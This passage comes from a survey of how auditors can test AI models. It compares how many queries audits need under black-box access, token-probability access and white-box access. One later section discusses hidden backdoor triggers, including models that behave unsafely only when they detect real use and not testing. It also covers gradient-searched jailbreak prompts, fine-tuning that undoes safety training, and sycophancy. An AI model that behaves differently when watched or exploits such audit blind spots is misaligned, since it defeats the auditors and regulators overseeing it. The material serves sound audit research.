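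An auditor can evaluate the model fewer times if the company helps. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, the auditor still collects on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs, where g is the gap the audit has to resolve, and sends them all to the company. The auditor then evaluates the model on only about 1/g of them. Ignoring constants, a gap of five percentage points would take 400 inputs and 20 evaluations.

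### Savings in experiments

Some models are simple enough for an auditor to learn almost entirely. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model audited 32 small models that predict death or dependency in patients. It used only queries to build substitutes whose outputs matched the originals' with an overall R² of 0.976 (1 would be a perfect match). The median run took 16 minutes. The neural networks were the hardest to imitate.

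An auditor cannot learn a large language model this way, but may still be able to guess which inputs will be informative. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted Yan and Zhang's approach to language models that score text. Their auditor estimates the gap between two groups in how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones. It trains two copies of BERT, a much smaller language model, to agree with the scores seen so far, while one copy makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the inputs on which the copies disagree most.

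This method brought the average error below 0.02 after 144 queries on a hate-speech classifier that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately biased. Stratified random sampling, which draws from each group separately, needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini had to infer people's occupations from short biographies, this method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. The advantage shrank when the audit could tolerate more error. At a tolerance of 0.05, the GPT-4.1-mini audit took 148 queries with this method and 212 with stratified sampling.

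These savings are consistent with the lower bound, which concerns the worst model and the worst distribution, but they lack the same kind of certainty. Hartmann and colleagues counted queries until the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, which they could do only because they already knew the right answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, they advise treating the interval between the two copies as a working guide, not a guarantee, because BERT differs so much from the model under audit. They add that any result applies only to the chosen metric and inputs, and only to the model at the time of the audit, since a later update may change the gap.

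Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, do not use the hypothesis class. If all features and answers take the values +1 or −1, any model can be written as a weighted sum of products of features. A large weight on age × income, for example, means the answer depends on that combination. These weights are the model's Fourier coefficients, and their squares add up to 1, so only a few can be large. The auditor finds the large ones by splitting the set of all products in two, estimating the total squared weight in each part, discarding any part whose total falls below a threshold, and splitting the rest again.

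Robustness (how stable the answers are under small random changes to the input) and individual fairness (whether similar people get the same answer) can both be computed from the squared weights. Ajarra and colleagues derive a query count of about 1/ε for these two properties. For gaps between groups, they derive 1/ε², which is no better than random sampling.

The 1/ε result is doubtful because its proof pairs every sample in one set with every sample in another and applies Hoeffding's inequality as if all the pairs were independent. Two sets of 100 samples make 10,000 pairs but contain only 200 independent observations.

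The experiments compare errors at budgets of 200 to 1,000 queries and do not list the number of queries saved. For a simple model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, the average error in the gap between groups was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for random sampling. In one test of robustness with 1,000 samples, the error was 0.078, compared with 0.333 for random sampling. Chance can't explain an average error of 0.333, because 1,000 properly drawn samples should come within 0.043 of a true rate 95% of the time. A possible reason is that the random baseline drew from the space of all possible inputs, while Ajarra and colleagues computed the true value from the dataset.

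An auditor can also save queries by stopping early. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with an allowed gap of five points between men and women. After each answer, the test compares how well the data fit a gap above five points with how well they fit a smaller one. It stops when one fits clearly better, or after 4,000 queries. The table shows the results for the better-trained network on two datasets. "High earners only" means the audit covered only people who actually earned more than $50,000.

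| Dataset and gap measured | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Fixed-size audit: queries and correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 4,000; 100% |
| ACS, everyone | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 4,000; 100% |
| Adult, high earners only | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 3,362; 100% |
| ACS, high earners only | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 4,000; 95% |

Early stopping uses 95% fewer queries when the violation is blatant, but when the true gap is close to the limit, the reduction is much smaller and the test often reaches no verdict. Where the table shows less than 100% for early stopping, the remaining runs were inconclusive. Across all the experiments with ordinary yes-or-no answers, early stopping gave wrong verdicts on only one network, in 10% of the runs for one of the two gaps. The fixed-size audit always gives a verdict, so the 5% missing from its result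 in the last row were wrong verdicts. However, Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping thresholds from a simpler kind of test and do not claim exact error rates for them. A regulator using such a test would also have to decide what an inconclusive audit means for the company, which again depends on who bears the burden of proof.

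## The view that auditors need token probabilities and control over sampling

Some audit questions concern the full distribution of a model's replies rather than a single rate, such as how often it refuses. Suppose a developer declares how likely its medical chatbot is to give each possible reply to a question about painkillers, perhaps by filing a reference version with a regulator. The auditor wants to know whether the public chatbot's replies follow the declared distribution. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) treats this as a fundamental question in verifying language models. An auditor who only reads replies may need more of them than it could ever collect. Token probabilities or control over sampling can reduce this number to hundreds or thousands, which is the main theoretical argument for grey-box access.

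### Comparing distributions by reading replies

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of replies. If the declared version warns about overdoses in 90% of its replies and the public chatbot does so in 80%, the distance is at least 0.1. The auditor wants a test that will probably accept a chatbot that matches the declared version and probably reject one at a distance of ε or more. If the distance is between 0 and ε, either verdict is acceptable.

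If there are n possible replies, the best test needs on the order of √n/ε² sampled replies in the worst case, a rate that *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) gives as optimal. The √n arises for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012), in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, explain it with an example in which all n replies are declared equally likely, but the real chatbot never gives half of them and gives the rest twice as often. The distance between the declared and real distributions is 0.5, but an auditor who doesn't know which half is missing can detect the difference only from how often replies repeat. Among m replies there are about m²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/n under the declaration or 2/n in reality, so repeats become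 likely only once m is close to √n.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible replies of ten tokens. Detecting a distance of 0.1 would take about 10²⁷ replies, ignoring constant factors. A chatbot that produced a billion replies per second would need about 30 billion years to produce that many. Real chatbots are often easier to check, because a few replies to a short question may have most of the probability, but long replies hardly ever repeat word for word.

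Measuring the distance takes even more replies than testing for a match, at least on the order of n/log n, or about 10⁴⁸ in this example.

### Looking up probabilities

*Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) studies testers who can draw samples and also look up the exact probability of any outcome they name. With these lookups, the number of queries they need no longer depends on n.

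To test for a match, the auditor draws a reply from the chatbot, looks up its probability and compares it with the declared probability. If the distance is at least ε, the replies that the chatbot gives more often than declared make up at least a fraction ε of its output. Each draw therefore has a probability of at least ε of revealing a mismatch, and the probability that k draws all fail to reveal one is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.05, 59 replies are enough for 95% confidence, regardless of how many replies are possible.

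Measuring the distance takes four steps.

1. Draw a reply x from the chatbot.
2. Look up its real probability P(x) and its declared probability Q(x).
3. Give the reply a score of 1 − Q(x)/P(x), or zero if that is negative.
4. Repeat, and average the scores.

A reply with a real probability of 0.02 and a declared probability of 0.01 scores 0.5. The expected score is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over all replies that the chatbot gives more often than declared, which is the total variation distance. Since every score is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did to refusals, and the auditor again needs 738 replies to get within 0.05 of the true distance with 95% confidence. Canonne and Rubinfeld show that the method tolerates small percentage errors in the look-ups.

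They also prove that no method can improve on 1/ε queries for testing or 1/ε² for measuring, apart from constant factors. In their hard case for testing, the distribution is uniform except that one outcome's probability is raised by ε and the probabilities of a block of others are lowered by ε in total. An auditor who draws random samples or looks up the probabilities of guessed outcomes is unlikely to find an altered outcome in far fewer than 1/ε tries. If a chatbot departs from its declaration in one reply per million, an auditor who doesn't know where to look may still need about a million queries.

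### Drawing from a chosen set of replies

Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues studied a different kind of access in *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (2012), as did Canonne, Ron and Servedio independently. The tester names a set of outcomes and receives a draw from the distribution restricted to that set. In Chakraborty and colleagues' example, an inspector can test whether a lottery machine is fair by loading just a few of the balls and seeing which comes out.

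This makes it easy to catch the chatbot that never gives half of the replies. The auditor draws one reply from the chatbot, picks another at random from all n possibilities, and asks for ten draws restricted to those two. If the declaration is true, each should come up about half the time. If the randomly picked reply is one the chatbot never gives, all ten draws return the other one, which would happen only once in 1,024 tries if the declaration were true. Testing five pairs takes 55 draws, catches the false declaration about 97% of the time, and wrongly rejects a true one about 0.5% of the time.

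The same idea works for smaller differences. If a distribution is far from uniform, some outcomes are too likely and others are too unlikely. The tester can find the first kind by drawing from the distribution and the second by picking outcomes uniformly. Canonne and colleagues compare pairs with one outcome of each kind, using about 1/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer.

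Pairs are less useful if the declared probabilities are very unequal. When one reply should be a million times more likely than another, the rarer one will hardly ever come up, whether or not the declaration is true. Canonne and colleagues instead compare a single reply with a set of replies that has a similar total probability under the declaration. Their test takes about 1/ε⁴ queries for any n. Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling*, reduced this to about 1/ε², which matches the lower bound. The number of queries in the test by Chakraborty and colleagues depends on n, but only through the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to get down to 1, which is five for n = 10⁵⁰.

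The table shows the orders of magnitude for 10⁵⁰ possible replies and ε = 0.1, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| What the auditor can do | Queries to test for a match | Queries to measure the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Read replies | 10²⁷ | at least 10⁴⁸ |
| Read replies and look up probabilities | 10 | 100 |
| Draw from any chosen set of replies | 100 | 10²⁰ |

The last figure comes from a method by Canonne and colleagues for measuring the distance from a uniform distribution. The method takes about 1/ε²⁰ queries, which does not depend on n but is far too many to be practical.

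Drawing from a chosen set also reveals only how likely its members are relative to each other. Canonne and colleagues describe a distribution in which one outcome has nearly all the probability and the rest equally share a tiny remainder φ. A tester who excludes the common outcome can see that the others are equally likely, but learns nothing about φ. Finding the probability of a rare outcome still takes on the order of 1/φ queries. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that testing some properties of distributions takes on the order of n queries even when the tester can choose which set to draw from.

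### What an interface can provide

Token probabilities let the auditor look up the probability of a given text. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) explains that this probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each given everything before it. If "Take" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "two" has probability 0.4 after "Take", and "tablets" has probability 0.9 after "Take two", then a reply begins "Take two tablets" with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. To get the probability that this is the complete reply, the auditor also multiplies by the probability that the model stops there.

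In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) calculated how many queries it takes to estimate the distance between two language models to within an error of ε. For replies of L tokens, an auditor who can see exact next-token probabilities needs on the order of L/ε² queries, or about 1,000 for ten tokens and ε = 0.1. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses pairs of models that can differ only at the end of hidden sequences of tokens, so the auditor has to follow a sequence for about L steps to learn whether the models differ there.

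An auditor who fixes the beginning of a reply gets conditional samples, but only for sets of replies that share a beginning. The auditor can't use this method to restrict the chatbot to two complete replies that start differently, or to all replies that mention the liver. In *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*, Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024) call arbitrary restrictions unrealistic, because anyone able to impose them would probably already have a full description of the distribution.

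Being able to choose the opening is enough to avoid needing about √n queries. For strings of L yes-or-no symbols, Adar and colleagues can test whether two distributions match using about L/ε² queries, a number that grows with the logarithm of n. If the distributions differ, the next symbol must have different probabilities after some openings. The tester picks a random length, draws an opening of that length from one distribution, and compares how often each symbol comes next in the two distributions. It tries many openings with a few draws each to catch rare large differences, and fewer openings with many draws each to catch widespread small ones.

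Language models choose from many more than two symbols. If an auditor can fix an opening but sees only the next token the model draws, Price and colleagues' method for measuring the distance takes about L²K/ε² draws, where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next. The auditor estimates each token's probability from repeated draws and, because errors build up along the reply, needs on the order of LK draws at each of the L positions.

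For replies of ten tokens and ε = 0.1, this is 200,000 draws if the model always chooses among 20 tokens, or a billion if it can choose any of 100,000. Both numbers are far smaller than 10⁴⁸. It is an open question whether the number of draws has to grow with the square of the length. Developers may still be reluctant to let auditors fix openings, because *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that such queries are enough to copy certain simple language models.

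### Short lists, unreliable scores and hidden reasoning

Commercial interfaces often provide much less than the theory assumes. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude gave no token probabilities, Azure's OpenAI service gave the top five, and GPT-4 and Gemini gave the top 20.

With only the top 20 token probabilities, the auditor can't calculate the exact probability of a reply that contains a less likely token. The list still gives an upper limit, because a missing token can't be more likely than the last one shown. If the 20th token has a probability of 0.00001, any reply that needs an unlisted token at that point has at most that probability. This may be enough to show that a reply is rare, but not that it is possible. An auditor who can set the start of the reply can add the missing token and read the probabilities of the tokens that follow,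 so that only the missing token's probability is unknown.

A developer may also restrict the model itself to the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so that all others actually have a probability of zero. Small numerical differences can then change which tokens are allowed. Price and colleagues ran identical weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang. For 500-token replies to one prompt, the total variation distance between the two programs' output distributions was 0.586, so someone shown a single reply could in principle tell which program produced it 79% of the time. About half of the distance came from replies containing a token that one program allowed and the other ruled out.

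A test that requires an exact match would therefore reject an honest developer who had only changed the serving software. The regulator has to allow some distance, and the auditor has to measure it under stated conditions. When Price and colleagues rescored the same replies in batches of 256 instead of 512, the estimate fell to 0.363. With batches of 1,024, it fell to 0.423.

The looked-up probabilities may also come from a slightly different distribution than the one that produces the replies. SGLang's built-in function for scoring a whole text gave a probability of zero to 37% of the replies SGLang had just written, because it computes scores differently. Price and colleagues avoided this by having SGLang regenerate each reply, forcing it to choose the same tokens and recording the probability at each step. Random noise was a smaller problem. In the noisiest of these tests, repeated look-ups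 varied by about 1.9%, which by their formula increases the number of queries needed for a 500-token reply by less than a fifth.

Token probabilities are also harder to use when a model's reasoning is hidden. If a model writes a chain of thought before it replies, the probability of a reply is an average over every chain it might have written, weighted by how likely each one is. The interface can at best give the reply's probability after the one chain the model happened to write. Suppose one chain in a million leads a chatbot to make a dangerous recommendation with probability 0.001, and no other chain leads to it. The overall probability is one in a billion, but an auditor looking up the reply's probability would see almost no sign of the risk until the rare chain occurred, after about a million tries. An auditor who could read and edit the chain of thought might write the dangerous one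 directly. Hidden reasoning prevents this, and forcing the model to reply without reasoning would test it under different conditions from those in which the public uses it.

### Scoring a reply the auditor can name

Where the look-ups work, they are most useful for very unlikely replies. Suppose an auditor worries that the chatbot might begin its reply with a particular nine-token sentence recommending a lethal dose. If each token has a probability of 0.1 given those before it, the chatbot will begin its reply with this sentence about once in a billion times. An auditor who can submit the sentence and see each token's probability can learn this from a single query.

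An auditor who only reads replies would have to collect about a billion of them, on average, to see the sentence once. The auditor would need three billion for a 95% chance of seeing it. At $10 per million tokens, those three billion replies would cost about $270,000, even if the auditor cut each one off after nine tokens.

Sampling control without token probabilities is a useful compromise. The auditor fixes the first few tokens of the sentence, counts how often the model produces the next one, and repeats this at each position. About 8,100 draws at each of the nine positions, or about 73,000 tokens in total, give an estimate of the sentence's probability with a typical error of 10%.

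But the auditor has to know which replies to score. The chatbot could recommend the same lethal dose in thousands of other ways, such as in grams instead of milligrams or as a number of tablets. If there were 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of one in a billion, the total risk would be one in a million, and an auditor who scored only one wording would underestimate it a thousandfold. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings the auditor has thought of gives only a minimum for the total risk. Scoring just the opening words of a reply helps somewhat, because their probability covers every reply that begins with them.

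The auditor also has to choose which prompts to check. Token probabilities describe the replies to a single prompt, and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice for only one of a billion possible forms may show no sign of it on the others. If the auditor wants to know whether any prompt produces dangerous advice, looking up probabilities reduces the number of replies to sample per prompt but may do little to narrow the search among prompts.

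The method suits audits in which the auditor already has the text, such as checking whether a model will reproduce a copyrighted passage or a private email from its training data. Liu and colleagues measure this risk as the average number of queries needed to extract the passage. They estimate it from each token's rank in the model's predictions, without generating any replies. Changing the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens does not change the order of the remaining tokens, so a token that ranks third can have a probability of at most one in three. If every token in a passage of ten ranks second, the chance of producing the passage from that prompt is at most 1 in 1,024 under any of these settings.

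### When answers come with explanations

Explanations, like token probabilities, can give an auditor more information from each query. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The auditor checks whether the decision ever depends on a certain feature, such as the applicant's sex. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature and see whether the decision changes. If it changes for at least 1% of pairs, testing 299 pairs gives at least a 95% chance of finding an example.

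One query is enough to tell whether a linear classifier uses a feature such as an applicant's sex, if the developer attaches a counterfactual explanation, which is the most similar input that would have received the opposite decision. The classifier's boundary is flat, so the shortest route to it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The explanation therefore changes the applicant's sex only when the classifier gives sex some weight, and always does so in that case.

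Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor explanation gives a range of similar inputs that receive the same decision. In the worst case, this range contains only inputs whose decisions the auditor could already infer. But in an experiment on an income dataset, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn the classifier to a given accuracy.

Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which reach a decision by checking a series of conditions on the input. The explanation lists the conditions that the tree checked. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the size of the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were much lower.

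| Dataset | Questions deep | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 15 | 54 | 905 |

These savings depend on simple models and exact explanations. A large language model has no single flat boundary, so one counterfactual could not settle whether a feature ever matters. Even for a linear classifier, an explanation that answers the auditor's question in one query also reveals all the weights up to a common scale, and the developer may want to keep those weights secret.

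The explanations must also be true. Yadav and colleagues note that an auditor could not tell if a developer used a different model to answer every query. If only the explanations might be false, the auditor could check them, but checking an anchor to within a margin Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries. Random testing takes only about 1/Δ queries to find a feature that affects a fraction Δ of pairs, so an auditor who distrusts the developer's anchors is better off ignoring them.

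## The view that auditors need the weights to find rare and concealed behaviour

Token probabilities are most useful to an auditor who already knows which prompt to send and which reply to look for, but a safety auditor often knows neither. A chatbot may behave dangerously only on unusual questions, or somebody may have deliberately hidden the dangerous behaviour. People who want auditors to have the weights argue that queries are a poor way to find such behaviour.

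### How many queries it takes to see a rare behaviour once

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice on a fraction p of the questions in the auditor's test collection. One random question misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so m random questions all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/p.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Random queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Occurrences per day at a billion queries |
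|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

The last column assumes that the public asks the same kinds of questions as the auditor. The query volume is realistic for a popular service. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the daily number of queries to language models in the billions.

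The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. After 3,000 questions without a dangerous reply, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. At a billion queries a day, the model could still produce up to a million dangerous replies daily.

Auditors can afford the queries needed to look for a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies, but judging the replies is harder. At $10 per million tokens, three million replies of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $30,000. Someone who read one reply a minute would need 50,000 hours to read them all. An automatic judge that raised a false alarm once in a thousand replies would flag about 3,000 harmless ones, and the auditor would have to separate the three or so real cases from these.

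Safety-trained models do seem to have rare behaviour of this kind. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any wording designed to get round safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it replied once to each, always choosing the most likely token. When it replied 10,000 times to each request with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures depend on the accuracy of the judge, which was a language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would make 63% of the requests appear to have drawn a harmful reply even if none had.

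### When the test questions differ from the real ones

Random testing works even worse if the dangerous questions are rarer in the test than in real use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava studies models that behave safely except on trigger inputs that are rare in testing but common after release. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

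The bound uses four quantities, and two of them reuse Greek letters that had other meanings in earlier calculations. Here ε is the fraction of test inputs that are triggers, and δ is the fraction of inputs in real use that are triggers. L is how much more harm the model does on a trigger than on any other input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is the number of queries. An auditor who draws m random test inputs and then estimates the average harm in real use will, in the worst case, have an expected error of at least

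(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares the unsafe model with a safe one that gives the same answers everywhere except on the triggers. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the auditor's sample contains no triggers, so the two models look identical and the auditor has to report the same estimate for both. Their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so the estimate is off by at least half that gap for one of the models. A slightly tighter version of the argument therefore raises the factor in the bound from 1/4 to 1/2.

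A hypothetical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose whenever a question uses the foreign brand name of a certain drug, and never otherwise, so L = 1. The name appears in one test question in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001), but in half the questions at a clinic in a country where the brand is popular (δ = 0.5). If the true harm is either 0 or 0.5, the auditor's expected error after 1,000 random test questions is at least 0.113. This bound falls to 0.046 after 10,000 questions and 0.006 after 30,000. If the chatbot gave the dangerous dose in only a tenth of its replies to such questions, the auditor would need about ten times as many test questions.

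The trigger could also be any sign that the model is in real use rather than under test. If no test input contains that sign, ε is zero, and the bound stays at δL/4 however many queries the auditor sends. In practice the auditor is worse off than the bound suggests. The proof assumes only two candidate models and a known δ, so a single sighting is enough to tell the auditor which model it is. A real auditor who found the brand name would still have to find out how often patients use it.

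A thoughtful auditor would choose questions deliberately, though, and might expose this chatbot in a few dozen queries by trying foreign brand names. For auditors who choose each question based on earlier answers, Srivastava proves a different bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε). The proof places triggers at random among all possible inputs, so any input the auditor picks is a trigger with probability ε, and learning that earlier inputs were harmless gives no information about the next one. The probability that m questions hit a trigger is therefore at most mε. Carefully chosen questions do no better than random ones because the triggers follow no pattern the auditor could exploit.

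With the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than the one for random testing. The triggers are scattered at random among real users' questions too, so on average only a fraction ε of those questions are triggers, and δ drops out of the formula. An auditor who reported no harm would understate the rate of harm by about one in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, that is still 100,000 dangerous replies, but the rate is far lower than harming half the patients at a clinic.

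Srivastava accepts this limit and explains that the large gap between testing and use can persist despite well-chosen queries only if someone where the model is used has privileged information. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, someone with a secret key can trigger the unsafe behaviour on every input, while no efficient auditor limited to queries can reliably tell the model from a safe one. Accidental weaknesses don't depend on such a secret. For example, a brand name that triggers one may be common in one country and rare in a test, but an auditor who knows the country may well think of it.

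### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a theorem about an auditor who can look inside the model and has a sample of inputs from real use. The auditor uses a probe that classifies each input as a trigger or not, based on the model's activations. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has a quality of 0.8, and a coin toss has a quality of 0.

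The method has three steps.

1. Run the probe on inputs from real use and correct the flagged share for the probe's known errors. If the 90% probe flags 26% of inputs, the true share of triggers is (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8, or 20%.
2. Estimate the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, again correcting for the probe's errors.
3. Weight the two averages by the shares from the first step and add them up.

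To estimate the true harm within a tolerance t, with a failure chance of at most η, the theorem requires (18/(γ²t²)) ln(12/η) inputs from real use and the same number from the test collection. For a quality γ of 0.8, a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure chance of 0.05, this is about 61,700 inputs from each. The number does not depend on how rare the triggers are in testing, which is the advantage of white-box access according to the theorem.

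But an auditor who has inputs from real use does not need a probe. They can send those inputs to the model, score the replies for harm and average the scores, which requires only black-box access. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 inputs are enough for the same tolerance and confidence, about one eighty-fourth of the 61,700 that the theorem requires. The theorem compares an auditor who has real inputs with one who doesn't, and the whole gain comes from the real inputs.

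The proof also has a flaw that matters when triggers are rare. It estimates the share of triggers from real inputs but the harm from test inputs, where triggers hardly ever occur. In the brand-name example, 61,700 test inputs would contain about six triggers. The probe would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 6,200 harmless questions, so the average harm among flagged inputs would be about 0.0009, when the harm on a real trigger is 1. The correction in the second step should undo this but doesn't, because the last line of its derivation drops a factor equal to the share of triggers. For this chatbot, the method's estimate of harm would converge to about 0.0005 instead of the true 0.5, so collecting more samples wouldn't correct it. Measuring the harm on real inputs and solving the equations correctly would repair the method, but it would still have no advantage over the plain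 average.

The theorem also doesn't cover how to obtain the probe. To know a probe's error rates, the auditor needs examples already labelled as triggers, and an auditor looking for concealed behaviour has none. Srivastava's own comparison with existing defences lists two white-box methods, grouping inputs by their activations and searching the weights for unusual patterns, among those that the worst-case triggers would defeat.

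A probe could still be useful for screening if experts' time is scarce and running the model is cheap, but it would have to be very accurate. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs, a probe that wrongly flags 10% of harmless inputs leaves the experts with 100,000 replies to read for each real case, compared with 100 if it wrongly flags 0.01%.

### What gradients, activations and fine-tuning add

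A stronger argument for access to the weights does not depend on this theorem. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. An auditor who wants evidence that a failure is absent has to understand something about how the model works.

Jagielski and colleagues built small networks that output zero except in one tiny region of their inputs. An auditor with the first-layer weights could work out where that region begins and ends without a single query, while one with only black-box access might need about 2⁸⁰ queries to find it. Large language models are much harder to read, but the example shows that a query bound can cease to apply once the auditor can see the parameters.

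An auditor can search for bad inputs by adding arbitrary tokens to a harmful request and using gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the probability of a harmful reply. The gradient is only a rough guide because tokens can't change by tiny amounts, so the auditor tries the most promising replacements, keeps any improvement, and repeats the process. Casper and colleagues report that this kind of search finds prompts that look like gibberish to people and that human testers would be very unlikely to try.

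An auditor can get some of this benefit without the target's weights. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from optimising a prompt on an open model and then sending it to the closed one. They regard this as an indirect white-box attack, and as a reason to give auditors direct white-box access. They also concede that prompts written by people, or with human guidance, are among the most effective attacks on language models. Their evidence dates from early 2024, when both the models and their defences were weaker.

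Gradients can also fail where the trigger is most sharply defined. In the small networks just described, the output is flat nearly everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Auditors can still find the trigger in these networks by reading the weights.

An auditor with access to activations can change them directly and see what it takes to produce a dangerous reply, instead of searching for a text that makes the chatbot misbehave. Activations can change smoothly, which makes the search easier. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are also easier to find this way because the model represents concepts more abstractly in its activations than in its input. If a model stays safe under such changes, the auditor has stronger assurance than if it had only withstood a list of prompts.

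Auditors can also read the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to users' politics could compare its replies to conservative and liberal users, but might pick the wrong topics. The auditor could instead check whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the activations. If it can't, that is better evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to users' politics. However, a more powerful classifier might succeed where the first one failed, and a model can represent a user's politics without acting on them.

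Fine-tuning can reveal behaviour that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. By doing the same, an auditor can learn what the model could do if somebody stole it or if the developer let customers fine-tune it. The auditor has to choose the examples carefully, because training a chatbot on information about lethal doses, for instance, may add information it did not already have.

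The last argument is for access to documents and data, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. If these show that the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, the auditor knows which biases to test for. The developer's own test results help the auditor avoid repeating work. Researchers who searched widely used image datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and no reasonable number of queries to a finished model would have traced the problem to its source. For the chatbot with a brand-name trigger, a log of patients' real questions would be more useful than the weights.

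Developers have argued the opposite. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It is more plausible for source code, which reveals little about what a network has learned, than for weights and activations.

### Estimating how often a rare reply occurs

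An auditor who finds one dangerous reply still doesn't know how common such replies are. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make this point about adversarial testing in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, and argue that nobody can decide whether a risk is tolerable without estimating its frequency. With access to the model's internals, auditors can use importance sampling to make such estimates from far fewer samples.

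Suppose a chatbot recommends a lethal dose in one in a million replies to a certain question. The auditor makes an altered copy that does so in one reply in ten, and draws 1,000 replies from the copy. About 100 of them recommend a lethal dose. For each of these, the auditor divides the reply's probability under the original model by its probability under the copy, and gets about 1/100,000. Adding up these ratios and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million replies for the same precision.

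The copy has to make every kind of lethal reply more likely, and by similar factors. If it often gives doses in milligrams but very rarely in tablets, the auditor will usually see no replies with doses in tablets and will underestimate the risk. When one does appear, its ratio is so large that the estimate jumps.

Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations as it writes. These numbers are the difference between the model's average activations on harmful examples and on harmless ones. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the estimates from plain sampling, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

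Yang and colleagues use gradients to change the weights of a copy of the model, making the target behaviour more likely while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting where they could best check the answers, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the correct value, on average. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters.

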